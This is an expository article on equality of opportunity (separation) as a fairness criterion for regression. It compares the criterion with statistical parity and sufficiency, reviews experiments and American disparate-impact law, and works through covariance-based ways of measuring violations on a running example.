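# Equality of opportunity in regression: the criterion and how to measure departures from it

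## What equality of opportunity requires of a prediction

Equality of opportunity is a fairness condition for statistical prediction. It holds when people with the same true outcome receive predictions with the same distribution, whatever their sex, race, age or other protected characteristic. Suppose a model estimates people's incomes from their education, occupation and place of residence. Among people who actually earn 40,000 dollars a year, equality of opportunity requires that each estimate be as common for men as for women. The same must hold at every other income.

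Most research on fair prediction concerns classification, where a model sorts cases into categories such as "will repay" and "will default". Regression, which predicts a number, has had less attention, although many decisions depend on amounts. *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification* (Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan, 2020) mentions credit limits, home loans and insurance premiums. Equality of opportunity can be stated in the same words for numbers as for categories, but it is much harder to check for numbers.

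### Terms

A regression is a formula that predicts a numerical outcome from other information about a case. The analyst chooses the formula's coefficients to keep its errors small on past cases whose outcomes are known, usually by minimising the average squared error. The outcome in the data is written y, and the prediction ŷ ("y-hat"). A regression of income on schooling might be ŷ = 5 + 2.5 × years, in thousands of dollars, which gives a prediction of 35 for a person with 12 years of school. If that person earns 40, the prediction is 5 too low.

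A protected attribute, S, is a characteristic on which predictions should not improperly depend. United States law recognises race, sex, religion, disability status and place of birth, among others (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023, in the textbook chapter *Classification*). S can be categorical or continuous, and can include several attributes. In *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty*, Scutari, Panero and Proissl (2021) predicted crime rates in American communities, with the proportions of African American and of foreign-born residents as protected attributes, and individual incomes, with gender and age as protected attributes.

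Predictions can still depend on S when it is left out of the formula, because other variables are correlated with it. Barocas and colleagues give the example of visits to Pinterest, which at the time of writing had a small correlation with being female. One such correlation is nearly useless for guessing someone's gender, but a browsing history contains many, and together they allow a fairly accurate guess. A model with no column for gender can therefore behave much as if it had one. This is a reason to put the fairness condition on the predictions rather than on the list of inputs.

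The variance of a quantity is its average squared difference from its mean. If two people earn 20 and 40, their mean income is 30 and the variance is 100. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. It is the average, across all cases, of the product of the two quantities' differences from their means. If the person earning 20 has S = −1 and the person earning 40 has S = +1, the mean of S is 0, the products are (−1)(−10) = 10 and (+1)(+10) = 10, and the covariance is 10.

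Two quantities ŷ and S are independent, written ŷ ⟂ S, when knowing one does not help at all in guessing the other. Income and the last digit of a telephone number are presumably independent. Independence implies a covariance of zero, but the converse is false. Suppose two people with S = −1 both have predictions of 30, while two people with S = +1 have predictions of 20 and 40. The covariance of ŷ and S is zero, but knowing S still helps in guessing ŷ.

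Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if they are independent among cases that share the same value of the third. Across a primary school, children with bigger feet read better because they are older, but among children of exactly the same age the link should mostly disappear. Conditioning can also create dependence. Two fair coin tosses are independent, but once we know that they match, we can work out either one from the other. So neither independence nor conditional independence guarantees the other.

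### The condition

Equality of opportunity is the conditional independence of the prediction and the protected attribute, given the outcome:

ŷ ⟂ S | y

Written out, it requires that for every outcome value y, every number t and any two values a and b of the protected attribute,

P(ŷ ≤ t | y, S = a) = P(ŷ ≤ t | y, S = b).

Everyone in the comparison has the same y, so if predictions have the same distribution in each group, errors do too. For example, an overestimate of 5,000 dollars or more must be as common among women who earn 40,000 dollars as among men who earn the same amount. The condition does not limit how common such overestimates are.

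The condition allows average predictions to differ between groups. If men in the population earn more on average, a model can satisfy the condition while predicting higher average incomes for men. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), who brought the condition into machine learning in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, describe this as letting the prediction depend on the protected attribute only through the outcome.

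A perfect predictor always satisfies equality of opportunity. If ŷ = y for everyone, then people with the same outcome get the same prediction, whatever their group. Hardt and colleagues count this as a main advantage over statistical parity (ŷ ⟂ S, with no conditioning on the outcome), which a perfect predictor fails whenever outcomes differ between groups. Some inaccurate predictors satisfy equality of opportunity for the same reason, such as a model that overestimates every income by exactly 5,000 dollars or one that predicts 30,000 dollars for everybody. An analyst therefore has to check accuracy separately.

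Very accurate models have little room for large violations of equality of opportunity, but the best prediction possible from incomplete information may still violate it substantially. Suppose men average 50 and women 30, in thousands of dollars, and the available predictors only partly determine income. Take a man and a woman who both earn 40. If the predictors reveal sex, a regression will tend to pull the man's prediction up towards 50 and the woman's down towards 30, because the group average is useful evidence when other information is incomplete. This reduces the average squared error but gives people with equal outcomes systematically different predictions. Barocas and colleagues show for yes-or-no outcomes that optimal scores generally violate the condition when the groups' outcome rates differ and the score leaves some uncertainty about the outcome. Their proof uses sufficiency (y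 ⟂ S | ŷ), a rival condition that swaps the roles of prediction and outcome.

To check equality of opportunity, an auditor needs data on the outcomes, the protected attributes and the predictions. The auditor does not need to see the formula behind the predictions. Steinberg and colleagues point out that there may not even be one, since the predictions may include decisions that people made by hand.

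This convenience limits what the criterion can detect, as Hardt and colleagues showed with two invented scenarios. In one, the best available score combines a relevant record, such as a driving history, with a trait such as a great-great-grandfather's profession, which tracks the protected attribute and adds no other information. In the other, the best score is a person's wealth, which determines the chance of repaying a loan and happens to correlate with the protected attribute. Many people would call the first score profiling but hesitate to say the same of the second. Yet the joint distribution of outcome, attribute and score can be identical in the two scenarios. Both scores then violate equality of opportunity to exactly the same degree, and no test that uses only those three variables can tell them apart, so finding the cause of a violation takes other evidence.

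### One condition, several names

Hardt and colleagues called the full condition "equalized odds" and explicitly defined it for outcomes and attributes of any type, including continuous ones. They called a weaker condition "equal opportunity" and defined it only for yes-or-no outcomes of which one is the advantaged one. In lending, equal opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan in every group, but it does not restrict how people who would default are treated.

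Scutari and colleagues, writing about regression, use "equality of opportunity" for the full condition and reserve "equality of odds" for the special case of a binary classifier with a single categorical attribute. *fairml* (Scutari, 2023), a paper on software for fitting fair regressions, also calls the criterion "equality of opportunity" and writes it as ŷ ⟂ S | y. From here on, "equality of opportunity" means the full condition, for any kind of outcome and at every value of it.

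The current literature more often uses the term "separation", the textbook name that Barocas and colleagues use. Two papers from early 2026, *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* and *Comparative Separation*, both take separation as the general term and equalized odds as its form for binary classification. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) marks the narrower criterion, equal opportunity, as "not generalizable" beyond two classes. Earlier authors had used the name "equal opportunity" for a different requirement, equal rates of correct prediction in every class, which Grazioso and colleagues rename "diagonal equality".

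The ideas predate these names. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace them to American research on educational and employment tests. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that a fair use of a test selects, from each group, the same share of the people who would succeed, which is equal opportunity in the narrow sense. In 1976 Petersen and Novick added the matching requirement for people who would not succeed, which gives equalized odds. For regression, the closest precursor is Richard Darlington's 1971 criterion, which requires zero correlation between test score and group after removing the linear effect of the outcome. It is equivalent to the full condition when score, group and outcome are jointly normal, but not in general.

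### From two outcomes to a continuum

With a binary outcome, the condition becomes simple enough to check by counting. Suppose a model predicts whether each of 200 loan applicants, 100 with S = −1 and 100 with S = +1, will repay or default.

| | S = −1 | S = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| People who repay | 40 | 80 |
| Of these, prediction is "repay" | 30 (75%) | 60 (75%) |
| People who default | 60 | 20 |
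| Of these, prediction is "repay" | 12 (20%) | 4 (20%) |

The prediction can take only two values, so a single percentage describes its distribution among people who repay, and another describes it among people who default. The true positive rate, the share of repayers correctly predicted to repay, is 75% in both groups. The false positive rate, the share of defaulters wrongly predicted to repay, is 20% in both groups. Here, ŷ ⟂ S | y requires only that each of these two rates be equal across groups. The share of repayers wrongly predicted to default is then also equal, since it is the remaining 25%. The model predicts repayment for 42 people in one group and 64 in the other, which the condition allows because the groups differ in how many people repay.

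If the model predicts repayment for 24 instead of 12 of the 60 defaulters with S = −1, their false positive rate rises to 40%, while the other group's stays at 20%. Equal opportunity in the narrow sense of Hardt and colleagues still holds, since the true positive rates have not changed, but the full condition fails because the false positive rates now differ.

The number of required equalities grows with the number of categories. With five possible outcomes and five possible predictions, two groups must match on 20 percentages, instead of the 2 required with two categories, because each outcome has its own distribution of predictions and four percentages determine each distribution. Each percentage is also estimated from fewer people.

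This counting does not work when the outcome is continuous. To compare men and women who earn exactly 23,417 dollars, an analyst needs several of each, and most datasets contain none. The income data that Scutari and colleagues used cover 4,908 people, and their crime data cover 810 communities. If the protected attribute S is also continuous, hardly anyone shares a value of S either, so there are no ready-made groups to compare.

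One remedy is to sort outcomes into bands, say 30,000 to 40,000 dollars, and compare the groups within each band, but this can show a violation where none exists because the groups' actual outcomes may differ within a band. Suppose the women in the band earn 31,000 and 32,000 dollars and the men earn 38,000 and 39,000. A perfect predictor always satisfies the condition, yet its predictions for these men would average 7,000 dollars more than its predictions for the women. Narrower bands reduce this error but leave fewer people in each band.

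Statisticians can instead model how the distribution of predictions changes with y, using data from people with nearby outcomes. They then have to work with conditional densities rather than simple rates, and Steinberg and colleagues identify this as the main computational obstacle. They avoid it by training additional classifiers to predict the protected group, and *FairReweighing* (2025) extends the approach to continuous attributes. *Comparative Separation* cautions that the additional models may add their own errors and biases to the measurement.

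*Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) calls the general condition strong and suggests requiring only that the average prediction at each outcome, and possibly the variance of the predictions, be the same for all values of S. Comparing averages alone is much easier, but Steinberg and colleagues object that it can overlook harmful differences in spread. For example, among people who earn 40,000, the estimates might run from 38,000 to 42,000 for women and from 20,000 to 60,000 for men, with the same average. A lender who turns away everyone with an estimate below 30,000 would then turn away some of these men and none of the women. An even simpler measure, a regression of ŷ on y and S together, captures only the linear part of the dependence.

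### The running example

A small artificial population makes it possible to check each measure by hand. Half of its members have S = −1 and half have S = +1. Each person also has two further quantities, U and ε, both standard normal (bell-shaped, with mean 0 and variance 1), independent of each other and of S. The outcome is their sum:

y = S + U + ε

For example, y could be income relative to the population average, in some convenient unit, with U representing observable qualifications and ε representing unobservable luck. A person with S = +1, U = 0.5 and ε = −1 has the outcome 0.5, and so does a person with S = −1, U = 1 and ε = 0.5. Equality of opportunity concerns the predictions for people like these two, who have the same outcome but belong to different groups.

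S has mean 0, and its squared distance from that mean is always 1, so its variance is 1. The variances of independent quantities add, so y has variance 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The average outcome is −1 in one group and +1 in the other, and the covariance of S and y is 1. The covariance of S and U is 0 by construction. Real predictors such as education usually correlate with S, so an analyst who wants a counterpart to U has to regress them on S and keep the residuals, which are the decorrelated predictors.

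Three predictors for this population differ only in the weight they give to S:

- the accurate predictor, ŷ = S + U
- the parity predictor, ŷ = U
- the equal-opportunity predictor, ŷ = 0.5S + U

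## Choosing between equality of opportunity and statistical parity

Equality of opportunity compares people who have the same outcome, while statistical parity compares whole groups. Statistical parity requires ŷ ⟂ S, so predictions must have the same distribution in every group, whatever the outcomes are. If a model estimates incomes, the share of women with an estimate above 40,000 dollars must equal the share of men with one, and likewise at every other threshold. A third criterion, sufficiency, compares people who received the same prediction. It requires y ⟂ S | ŷ, so among people with an estimate of 40,000 dollars, actual incomes must have the same distribution for men and women.

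If outcomes have the same distribution in every group, a perfect predictor satisfies parity, equality of opportunity and sufficiency. Suppose instead that men earn more on average. Parity then requires predictions to have the same distribution for men and women, but it allows systematically different predictions for a man and a woman who earn the same. Equality of opportunity allows predictions to differ between the two groups overall, but not systematically between men and women with the same income. Sufficiency allows both kinds of difference, as long as a given prediction carries the same information about a man's income as about a woman's.

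Ordinary regression tends towards sufficiency. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average outcome among people who share the same predictors. If S is one of those predictors, men with a prediction of 40 earn 40 on average, and so do women. Full sufficiency also requires the spread of outcomes to match between the groups, unless the outcome is binary, because the average then determines the whole distribution.

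The running example shows how the three criteria differ. Its three predictors have the form ŷ = aS + U, with a = 1, 0 or 0.5.

- The average prediction in a group is aS, so the groups differ by 2a.
- People with outcome y have U + ε = y − S. Since U and ε are independent and have the same distribution, U makes up half of that sum on average. The average prediction at outcome y is therefore aS + (y − S)/2 = y/2 + (a − 0.5)S, and the groups differ by 2a − 1.
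- The outcome equals ŷ + (1 − a)S + ε, so among people with the same prediction, average outcomes differ by 2 − 2a.

| Predictor | Gap in average prediction | Gap in average prediction at the same outcome | Gap in average outcome at the same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, S + U | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Parity, U | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Equal-opportunity, 0.5S + U | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each gap is the average for S = +1 minus the average for S = −1. The underlying distributions are all normal, with the same variance in both groups, so a gap of zero means the criterion holds in full. Each predictor meets exactly one criterion. The parity predictor's gap of −1 means that someone with S = +1 receives, on average, a prediction 1 unit lower than someone with S = −1 and the same outcome.

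### The conflict when the outcome is binary

No choice of a makes two of these gaps zero at once. For binary outcomes, parity and equality of opportunity cannot both hold if y depends on S and ŷ depends on y. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020), a survey, includes this general result as a proposition.

To prove it, let π_a be the share of group a with y = 1. Let F₁(t) be the share of people with y = 1 whose prediction is at most t, and F₀(t) the same share among people with y = 0. Under equality of opportunity, F₁ and F₀ are the same in every group, so

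P(ŷ ≤ t | S = a) = π_a F₁(t) + (1 − π_a) F₀(t).

Subtracting the same expression for group b gives

P(ŷ ≤ t | S = a) − P(ŷ ≤ t | S = b) = (π_a − π_b)(F₁(t) − F₀(t)).

Parity requires the left side to be zero for every t and every pair of groups. If y depends on S, then π_a and π_b differ for some pair, and if ŷ depends on y, then F₁ and F₀ differ at some t. When both dependences hold, the product of these two differences is not zero for that pair and that t, so parity fails.

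The lending example from the previous section agrees with the formula. With repayment rates of 40% and 80%, a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 20%, the gap in predicted repayment should be (0.40 − 0.80)(0.75 − 0.20) = −0.22, and the model predicts repayment for 42% of one group and 64% of the other. Removing that gap while keeping equality of opportunity requires equal true and false positive rates. Del Barrio and colleagues remark that this is possible but not useful, since the model would then predict repayment equally often for repayers and defaulters.

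### More than two outcome values

The survey states the proposition for outcomes of any kind, but its detailed argument covers only the binary case. The one-line general proof in its appendix starts from a different condition, ŷ ⟂ y | S. The general claim is false, as a counterexample shows. Let y take three values, and let ŷ be 0 or 1.

| | y = 0 | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of group A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
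| Share of group B | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Chance that ŷ = 1, in both groups | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Equality of opportunity holds because the chance of a positive prediction depends only on y. The overall chance is (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.8)/3 = 0.5 in group A and 0.2/6 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.8/6 = 0.5 in group B. So statistical parity holds too, although y depends on S and ŷ depends on y.

Group B has fewer people than group A at both extremes. Having fewer at y = 0 raises its share of positive predictions, and having fewer at y = 2 lowers it by the same amount. This cancellation cannot happen with a binary outcome, because a group with fewer people at one value must have more at the other. The same numbers are a counterexample to the claim in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) that parity and equality of opportunity are incompatible "even for multiple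 classes" whenever the groups' outcome rates differ.

The cancellation depends on how coarse the predictions are. If the model in this example predicted y exactly, equality of opportunity would still hold, but a third of group A and two thirds of group B would receive the prediction 1. In general, both criteria hold only if

Σ P(ŷ ≤ t | y) × [P(y | S = a) − P(y | S = b)] = 0 for every t,

where the sum runs over the values of y. A two-valued prediction imposes a single equation of this kind for each pair of groups. A prediction with many values imposes many, and a difference in outcomes is less likely to satisfy them all.

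### The conflict in regression

For regression, a simple assumption brings the conflict back. Suppose that the average prediction rises or falls with the outcome along a straight line, E[ŷ | y] = c + ψy. Under equality of opportunity, the same line applies in every group. Averaging it over the outcomes in each group gives

E[ŷ | S] = c + ψ E[y | S],

so the gap between two groups' average predictions is ψ times the gap between their average outcomes. The covariances follow the same pattern. Replacing each prediction with the average prediction for people with the same y and S leaves its covariance with S unchanged, and that average is c + ψy, so

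cov(ŷ, S) = ψ cov(y, S).

Statistical parity requires groups to have equal average predictions. When their average outcomes differ, this is possible only if ψ = 0, meaning the average prediction is the same at every outcome.

In the running example, the equal-opportunity predictor averages y/2 at outcome y, so ψ = 0.5. Since cov(y, S) = 1, the formula gives cov(ŷ, S) = 0.5. Calculating the covariance of 0.5S + U with S directly gives the same value, because 0.5S contributes 0.5 × 1 and U contributes nothing.

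The three-valued counterexample also fits the formula. Its chances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 lie on a straight line with ψ = 0.3, and the average outcome is 1 in both groups, so both groups have the same chance of a positive prediction. If the chances lie on a curve instead, the two criteria can hold together even when average outcomes differ. One example has chances of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, with outcome shares of (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) in one group and (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) in the other. The average outcomes are 1.2 and 1.1, yet both groups have a 0.58 chance of a positive prediction. In such cases the shape of the curve must closely match the difference in outcomes, which an analyst should not expect in real data.

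Sufficiency is harder to reconcile with parity. Sufficiency means that people with the same prediction have the same distribution of outcomes in every group, and parity means that every group has the same distribution of predictions. Together, they imply that every group has the same overall distribution of outcomes. So if y depends on S in any way, at least one of the criteria must fail, whatever values y can take.

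Sufficiency also conflicts with equality of opportunity when outcomes differ between groups, apart from special cases such as perfect prediction. The lending model satisfies equality of opportunity, but in one group 30 of the 42 people (71%) it predicts will repay do so, compared with 60 of 64 (94%) in the other. An applicant's group therefore gives the lender information about repayment that the prediction does not.

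### An experiment on removing group information

Parity and equality of opportunity correspond to two ways of hiding group membership from a model, which Parikh and colleagues compared in September 2026. Many models convert their inputs into an internal list of numbers, called a representation, and compute the prediction from that list alone. Researchers have often recovered a patient's sex or race from the representations of medical imaging models, even when the models never received it. A common response is to train the model so that its representation has the same distribution in every group. If this succeeds completely, the predictions satisfy parity. A developer can instead match the distributions only among people with the same outcome, which secures equality of opportunity.

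The researchers tried both approaches on five tabular datasets and on two chest X-ray tasks, detecting edema (fluid build-up) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). To widen the difference in outcomes between groups, they deleted half the positive cases from the group that had fewer of them, which in the X-ray data meant half the women with the disease. The table gives averages over three training runs with different random seeds. The parity gap is the difference between groups in the share of positive predictions, and the equalized-odds gap measures how far their true and false positive rates differ. "Overall" and "within" show whether group information was removed overall or within outcome classes.

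| Dataset | Parity gap: ordinary training | Overall | Within | Equalized-odds gap: ordinary training | Overall | Within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Dutch (census) | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Communities & Crime | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
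| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| X-ray, edema | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| X-ray, cardiomegaly | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Overall removal cut the parity gap to 0.05 or less on every task. On four datasets it also increased the equalized-odds gap, most of all on the Dutch data, where ordinary training had produced almost no such gap. Removal within outcome classes reduced the equalized-odds gap on six of the seven tasks, all except Communities & Crime, where one of the groups compared has fewer than 80 rows. This method usually left much of the parity gap, which equality of opportunity allows.

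The Dutch result fits well with the claim in the paper's subtitle that removing demographic information can create new bias. But on COMPAS and both X-ray tasks, overall removal reduced both gaps. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out bringing both gaps to zero but allows both to shrink when a model starts with large violations. The removal was also incomplete. On the X-ray tasks, separate classifiers trained to predict the patient's sex from the representation scored 0.98 before overall removal and 0.62 to 0.64 after it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All the tasks were classification, and the deletions made the outcome gaps larger than in the original data, so the size of these effects is weak evidence for what would happen in a regression on unaltered data.

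In another experiment, the researchers trained models on data in which both groups had equal outcome rates, then tested them on populations with increasingly unequal rates. With overall removal, the parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. With removal within outcome classes, the equalized-odds gap fell from 0.05 to 0.03, while the parity gap grew from 0.01 to 0.32.

If the lending model's inputs have the same distribution among repayers in every town, and likewise among defaulters, its rates of 75% and 20% carry over to any town, and so does equality of opportunity. But the model predicts repayment equally often for both groups only in towns where the groups repay equally often. An auditor who certifies parity in one town therefore has less reason to expect it in another than one who certifies equality of opportunity.

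### The arguments for each criterion

Supporters of equality of opportunity value it because it always allows a perfect predictor, whereas parity can rule one out. Some differences in outcomes between groups are also real and relevant. Parikh and colleagues mention breast cancer, which is rare in men. A model that satisfied parity would have to assign men and women the same distribution of predicted risk, so it would alarm many healthy men, miss many sick women, or both.

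Parity can also hold for a model that serves one group badly. In the running example, a model could predict U for people with S = +1 and draw a random number from U's bell curve for everyone with S = −1. Predictions would have the same distribution in both groups, but they would be worthless for half the population. Equality of opportunity would fail, because predictions would rise with the outcome in only one group.

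The main objection to equality of opportunity is that it takes the outcome as given. If past discrimination lowered women's pay, a model can predict that lower pay perfectly and still satisfy the criterion. Scutari and colleagues, following Wachter and colleagues (2021), call criteria that condition on the true outcome "bias-preserving" and criteria that do not rely on it "bias-transforming". On this view, parity's rejection of the perfect predictor is a reason to use parity where the historical data reflect injustice, although many authors treat that rejection as a defect. An auditor can also check parity where reliable outcomes do not exist, because the check requires only the predictions and the protected attribute.

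The formula for regression makes the objection more precise. Under equality of opportunity, a share ψ of the gap in average outcomes passes into the predictions. This share is half for the equal-opportunity predictor in the running example and 1 for a perfect predictor, which passes on the whole gap. The objection is therefore strongest against very accurate models, which equality of opportunity favours most.

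Whether predictions should reproduce the gap depends on how they are used. Suppose an employer sets salary offers by predicting what each applicant earned elsewhere. If women earned less because other employers underpaid them, accurate predictions would carry that underpayment into the new job, and parity would keep it out of the average offer. Suppose instead that a bank uses the same predictions to decide how large a loan each applicant can afford. The women's lower incomes may be equally unjust, but ignoring them would leave some women with repayments they cannot meet. In both cases, parity changes the predictions but not the incomes being predicted. The term "bias-transforming" can obscure this, and it also applies to parity in cases such as breast cancer, where the difference in outcomes is not an injustice.

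A recorded outcome can also be inaccurate. del Barrio and colleagues recommend equality of opportunity when past practice has turned a fair score into a biased recorded outcome, but the bias-preserving objection seems to apply in just that setting. Their recommendation assumes that, among people with the same recorded outcome, the fair score has the same distribution in every group. Suppose managers took one point off every woman's performance rating. A woman with a recorded 3 then deserved a 4, while a man with a recorded 3 deserved a 3. The assumption fails, and a model that treats these two people alike repeats the managers' error.

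Parikh and colleagues raise a different problem, which arises even when every record is correct. An outcome recorded only as "disease" or "no disease" does not show whether patients with the disease are sicker in one group than in the other. If they are, giving both groups the same distribution of risk scores hides a difference that doctors need to see. Regression can lessen this problem by using severity as the outcome and comparing equally sick patients. It does not help with relevant differences that the severity measure leaves out, such as when two forms of a disease are equally severe but need different treatment.

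### Parity and American employment law

In American employment law, the doctrine closest to statistical parity is disparate impact, under which an employer can be liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, whatever the employer intended. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces the doctrine to a 1971 Supreme Court decision, Griggs v. Duke Power Co. A common yardstick is the four-fifths rule, which treats a group's selection rate as suspect if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If the lending model's 42% and 64% were hiring rates, their ratio of 66% would fall below that threshold, even though the model satisfies equality of opportunity. The doctrine does not require parity, because an employer can defend a disparity by showing that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.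 Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which issues legal opinions within the executive branch, concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), including the Uniform Guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal employment discrimination statute. According to the Justice Department's summary of the objection, the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results. Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair, defends the doctrine in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) as one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated hiring tools. The opinion does not amend Title VII or end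 private and state-law claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). By October 2026 the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its guidelines for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported, and the federal regulatory agenda projected that the withdrawal would take effect in January 2027.

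## Measuring the violation by covariance

The simplest measure of the dependence between predictions and a protected attribute is their covariance, cov(ŷ, S). Zafar and colleagues (2019) used it to build fair regressions. According to Scutari, their method minimizes the average squared error while keeping |cov(ŷ, Sᵢ)| below a limit c for each protected attribute Sᵢ separately. In a linear model, cov(ŷ, Sᵢ) is a weighted sum of the predictors' covariances with Sᵢ, so the limit is easy to impose.

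This covariance does not include the outcome, so it concerns statistical parity. In the running example, where ŷ = aS + U, it equals a, which is 1 for the accurate predictor, 0 for the parity predictor and 0.5 for the equal-opportunity predictor. An auditor who used it to check equality of opportunity would pass the parity predictor, which violates that condition, and flag the equal-opportunity predictor, the only one of the three that meets it.

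Even as a measure of parity, the covariance compares only averages. *Fairness Constraints* (2015), an earlier paper from the same research group, used the covariance of S with a case's signed distance from a classifier's decision boundary, which is positive for cases on the "yes" side. Even in a large sample, this covariance need not be close to zero when every group has the same rate of positive decisions, contrary to what the paper states. If the distances are −1 and 1 in one group and −1 and 3 in the other, half of each group gets a positive decision, but the average distances are 0 and 1, so the covariance is not zero.

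The size of a covariance is also hard to interpret. If S is 1 for a share p of the population and 0 for the rest, then

cov(ŷ, S) = p(1 − p) × (gap between the two average predictions).

A gap of 10,000 dollars gives a covariance of 2,500 when the groups are equally large, but only 99 when one group is 1% of the population. So the same limit c allows a much larger gap when the minority is small. Changing the units from dollars to thousands of dollars divides the covariance by 1,000. Scutari objects that c is hard to choose because it has no upper bound, and the *fairml* software limits the correlation instead by default. Correlation doesn't depend on the units, but it also shrinks when one group is small.

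### Taking the outcome into account

The previous section showed how much covariance equality of opportunity allows. If the average prediction follows a straight line in the outcome, the condition implies cov(ŷ, S) = ψ cov(y, S), where the slope ψ is cov(ŷ, y)/var(y). Subtracting the allowed amount from the actual covariance leaves the partial covariance:

cov(ŷ, S) − cov(ŷ, y) cov(y, S) / var(y).

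The same quantity comes from removing the linear effect of y from both variables. Regress ŷ on y, which gives the slope b = cov(ŷ, y)/var(y), and keep the residuals. Regress S on y, which gives the slope d = cov(y, S)/var(y), and keep those residuals too. The covariance of the two sets of residuals is

cov(ŷ − by, S − dy) = cov(ŷ, S) − d cov(ŷ, y) − b cov(y, S) + bd var(y).

Apart from their signs, the last three terms all equal cov(ŷ, y) cov(y, S)/var(y). Two are subtracted and one is added, so together they subtract this quantity once.

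An auditor can get a more readable number from the check regression, which predicts the prediction itself:

ŷ = constant + ψy + φS + residual.

The coefficient φ is the difference in predictions that goes with a one-unit difference in S among people with the same outcome, as far as a straight-line model can capture it. It equals the partial covariance divided by the variance that S has left after the removal of y:

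φ = partial covariance / (var(S) − cov(y, S)²/var(y)).

If S is 0 for women and 1 for men, φ is the gap between men's and women's predictions at equal outcomes. With codes of −1 and +1, the gap is 2φ. Swapping the two codes changes the sign of φ. If S is age in years, φ is the change in the prediction per year of age. A group's small size shrinks the covariance but does not by itself shrink φ.

The partial correlation removes the units altogether. It is the correlation between the two sets of residuals and lies between −1 and 1. StatsDirect's *Partial Correlation* gives the standard formula, which needs only the three ordinary correlations. In the notation used here it is

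(r(ŷ, S) − r(ŷ, y) r(y, S)) / √[(1 − r(ŷ, y)²)(1 − r(y, S)²)].

Except when a denominator is zero, all three measures are zero in the same cases, but they can differ greatly in how large they make a violation look. Suppose ŷ = y + 0.01S. Removing y from ŷ leaves only a multiple of S's residual, so the partial correlation is 1, its maximum, even though the two groups in the running example would get predictions only 0.02 apart at the same outcome. A very accurate model can therefore have a high partial correlation and a very small φ. Someone deciding whether a violation matters to the people affected should look at φ first.

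### The calculation in steps

1. Collect y, ŷ and S for the same people. Code a two-group attribute with two numbers, and give an attribute with k categories k − 1 columns of zeros and ones.
2. Compute the variances of ŷ, y and S and the three covariances between them.
3. Subtract cov(ŷ, y) cov(y, S)/var(y) from cov(ŷ, S). The result is the partial covariance.
4. Divide it by var(S) − cov(y, S)²/var(y) to get φ. For two groups, multiply φ by the difference between their codes to get the gap in predictions at equal outcomes.
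5. To get the partial correlation, divide the partial covariance by the square root of the product of two remaining variances, var(S) − cov(y, S)²/var(y) and var(ŷ) − cov(ŷ, y)²/var(y).

Any regression software will produce φ directly from the check regression. This is also easier with several protected attributes, but φ then has a slightly different meaning. In a check regression that includes both sex and age, the coefficient on sex compares men and women of the same age and outcome, whereas Steps 3 and 4, applied to sex alone, compare men and women with the same outcome regardless of age.

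The accurate predictor, ŷ = S + U, has covariance 1 with S. Since y = S + U + ε, its covariance with y is 1 + 1 = 2. With cov(y, S) = 1 and var(y) = 3, the partial covariance is 1 − 2 × 1/3 = 1/3. After y is removed, the variance of S is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, so φ = (1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5. The variance of ŷ falls from 2 to 2 − 4/3 = 2/3, so the partial correlation is (1/3)/√(2/3 × 2/3) = 0.5. The other two columns follow the same way.

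| | Accurate, S + U | Parity, U | Equal-opportunity, 0.5S + U |
|---|---|---|---|
| cov(ŷ, S) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| cov(ŷ, y) | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Covariance allowed, cov(ŷ, y) cov(y, S)/var(y) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Partial covariance | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| φ | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Partial correlation | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The codes for S differ by 2, so among people with equal outcomes, the accurate predictor's predictions are on average 1 higher for S = +1 than for S = −1, and the parity predictor's are 1 lower. The previous section derived the same gaps, 1 and −1, from the formula for the average prediction at each outcome, while this derivation uses only variances and covariances.

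### Why accuracy and parity err in opposite directions

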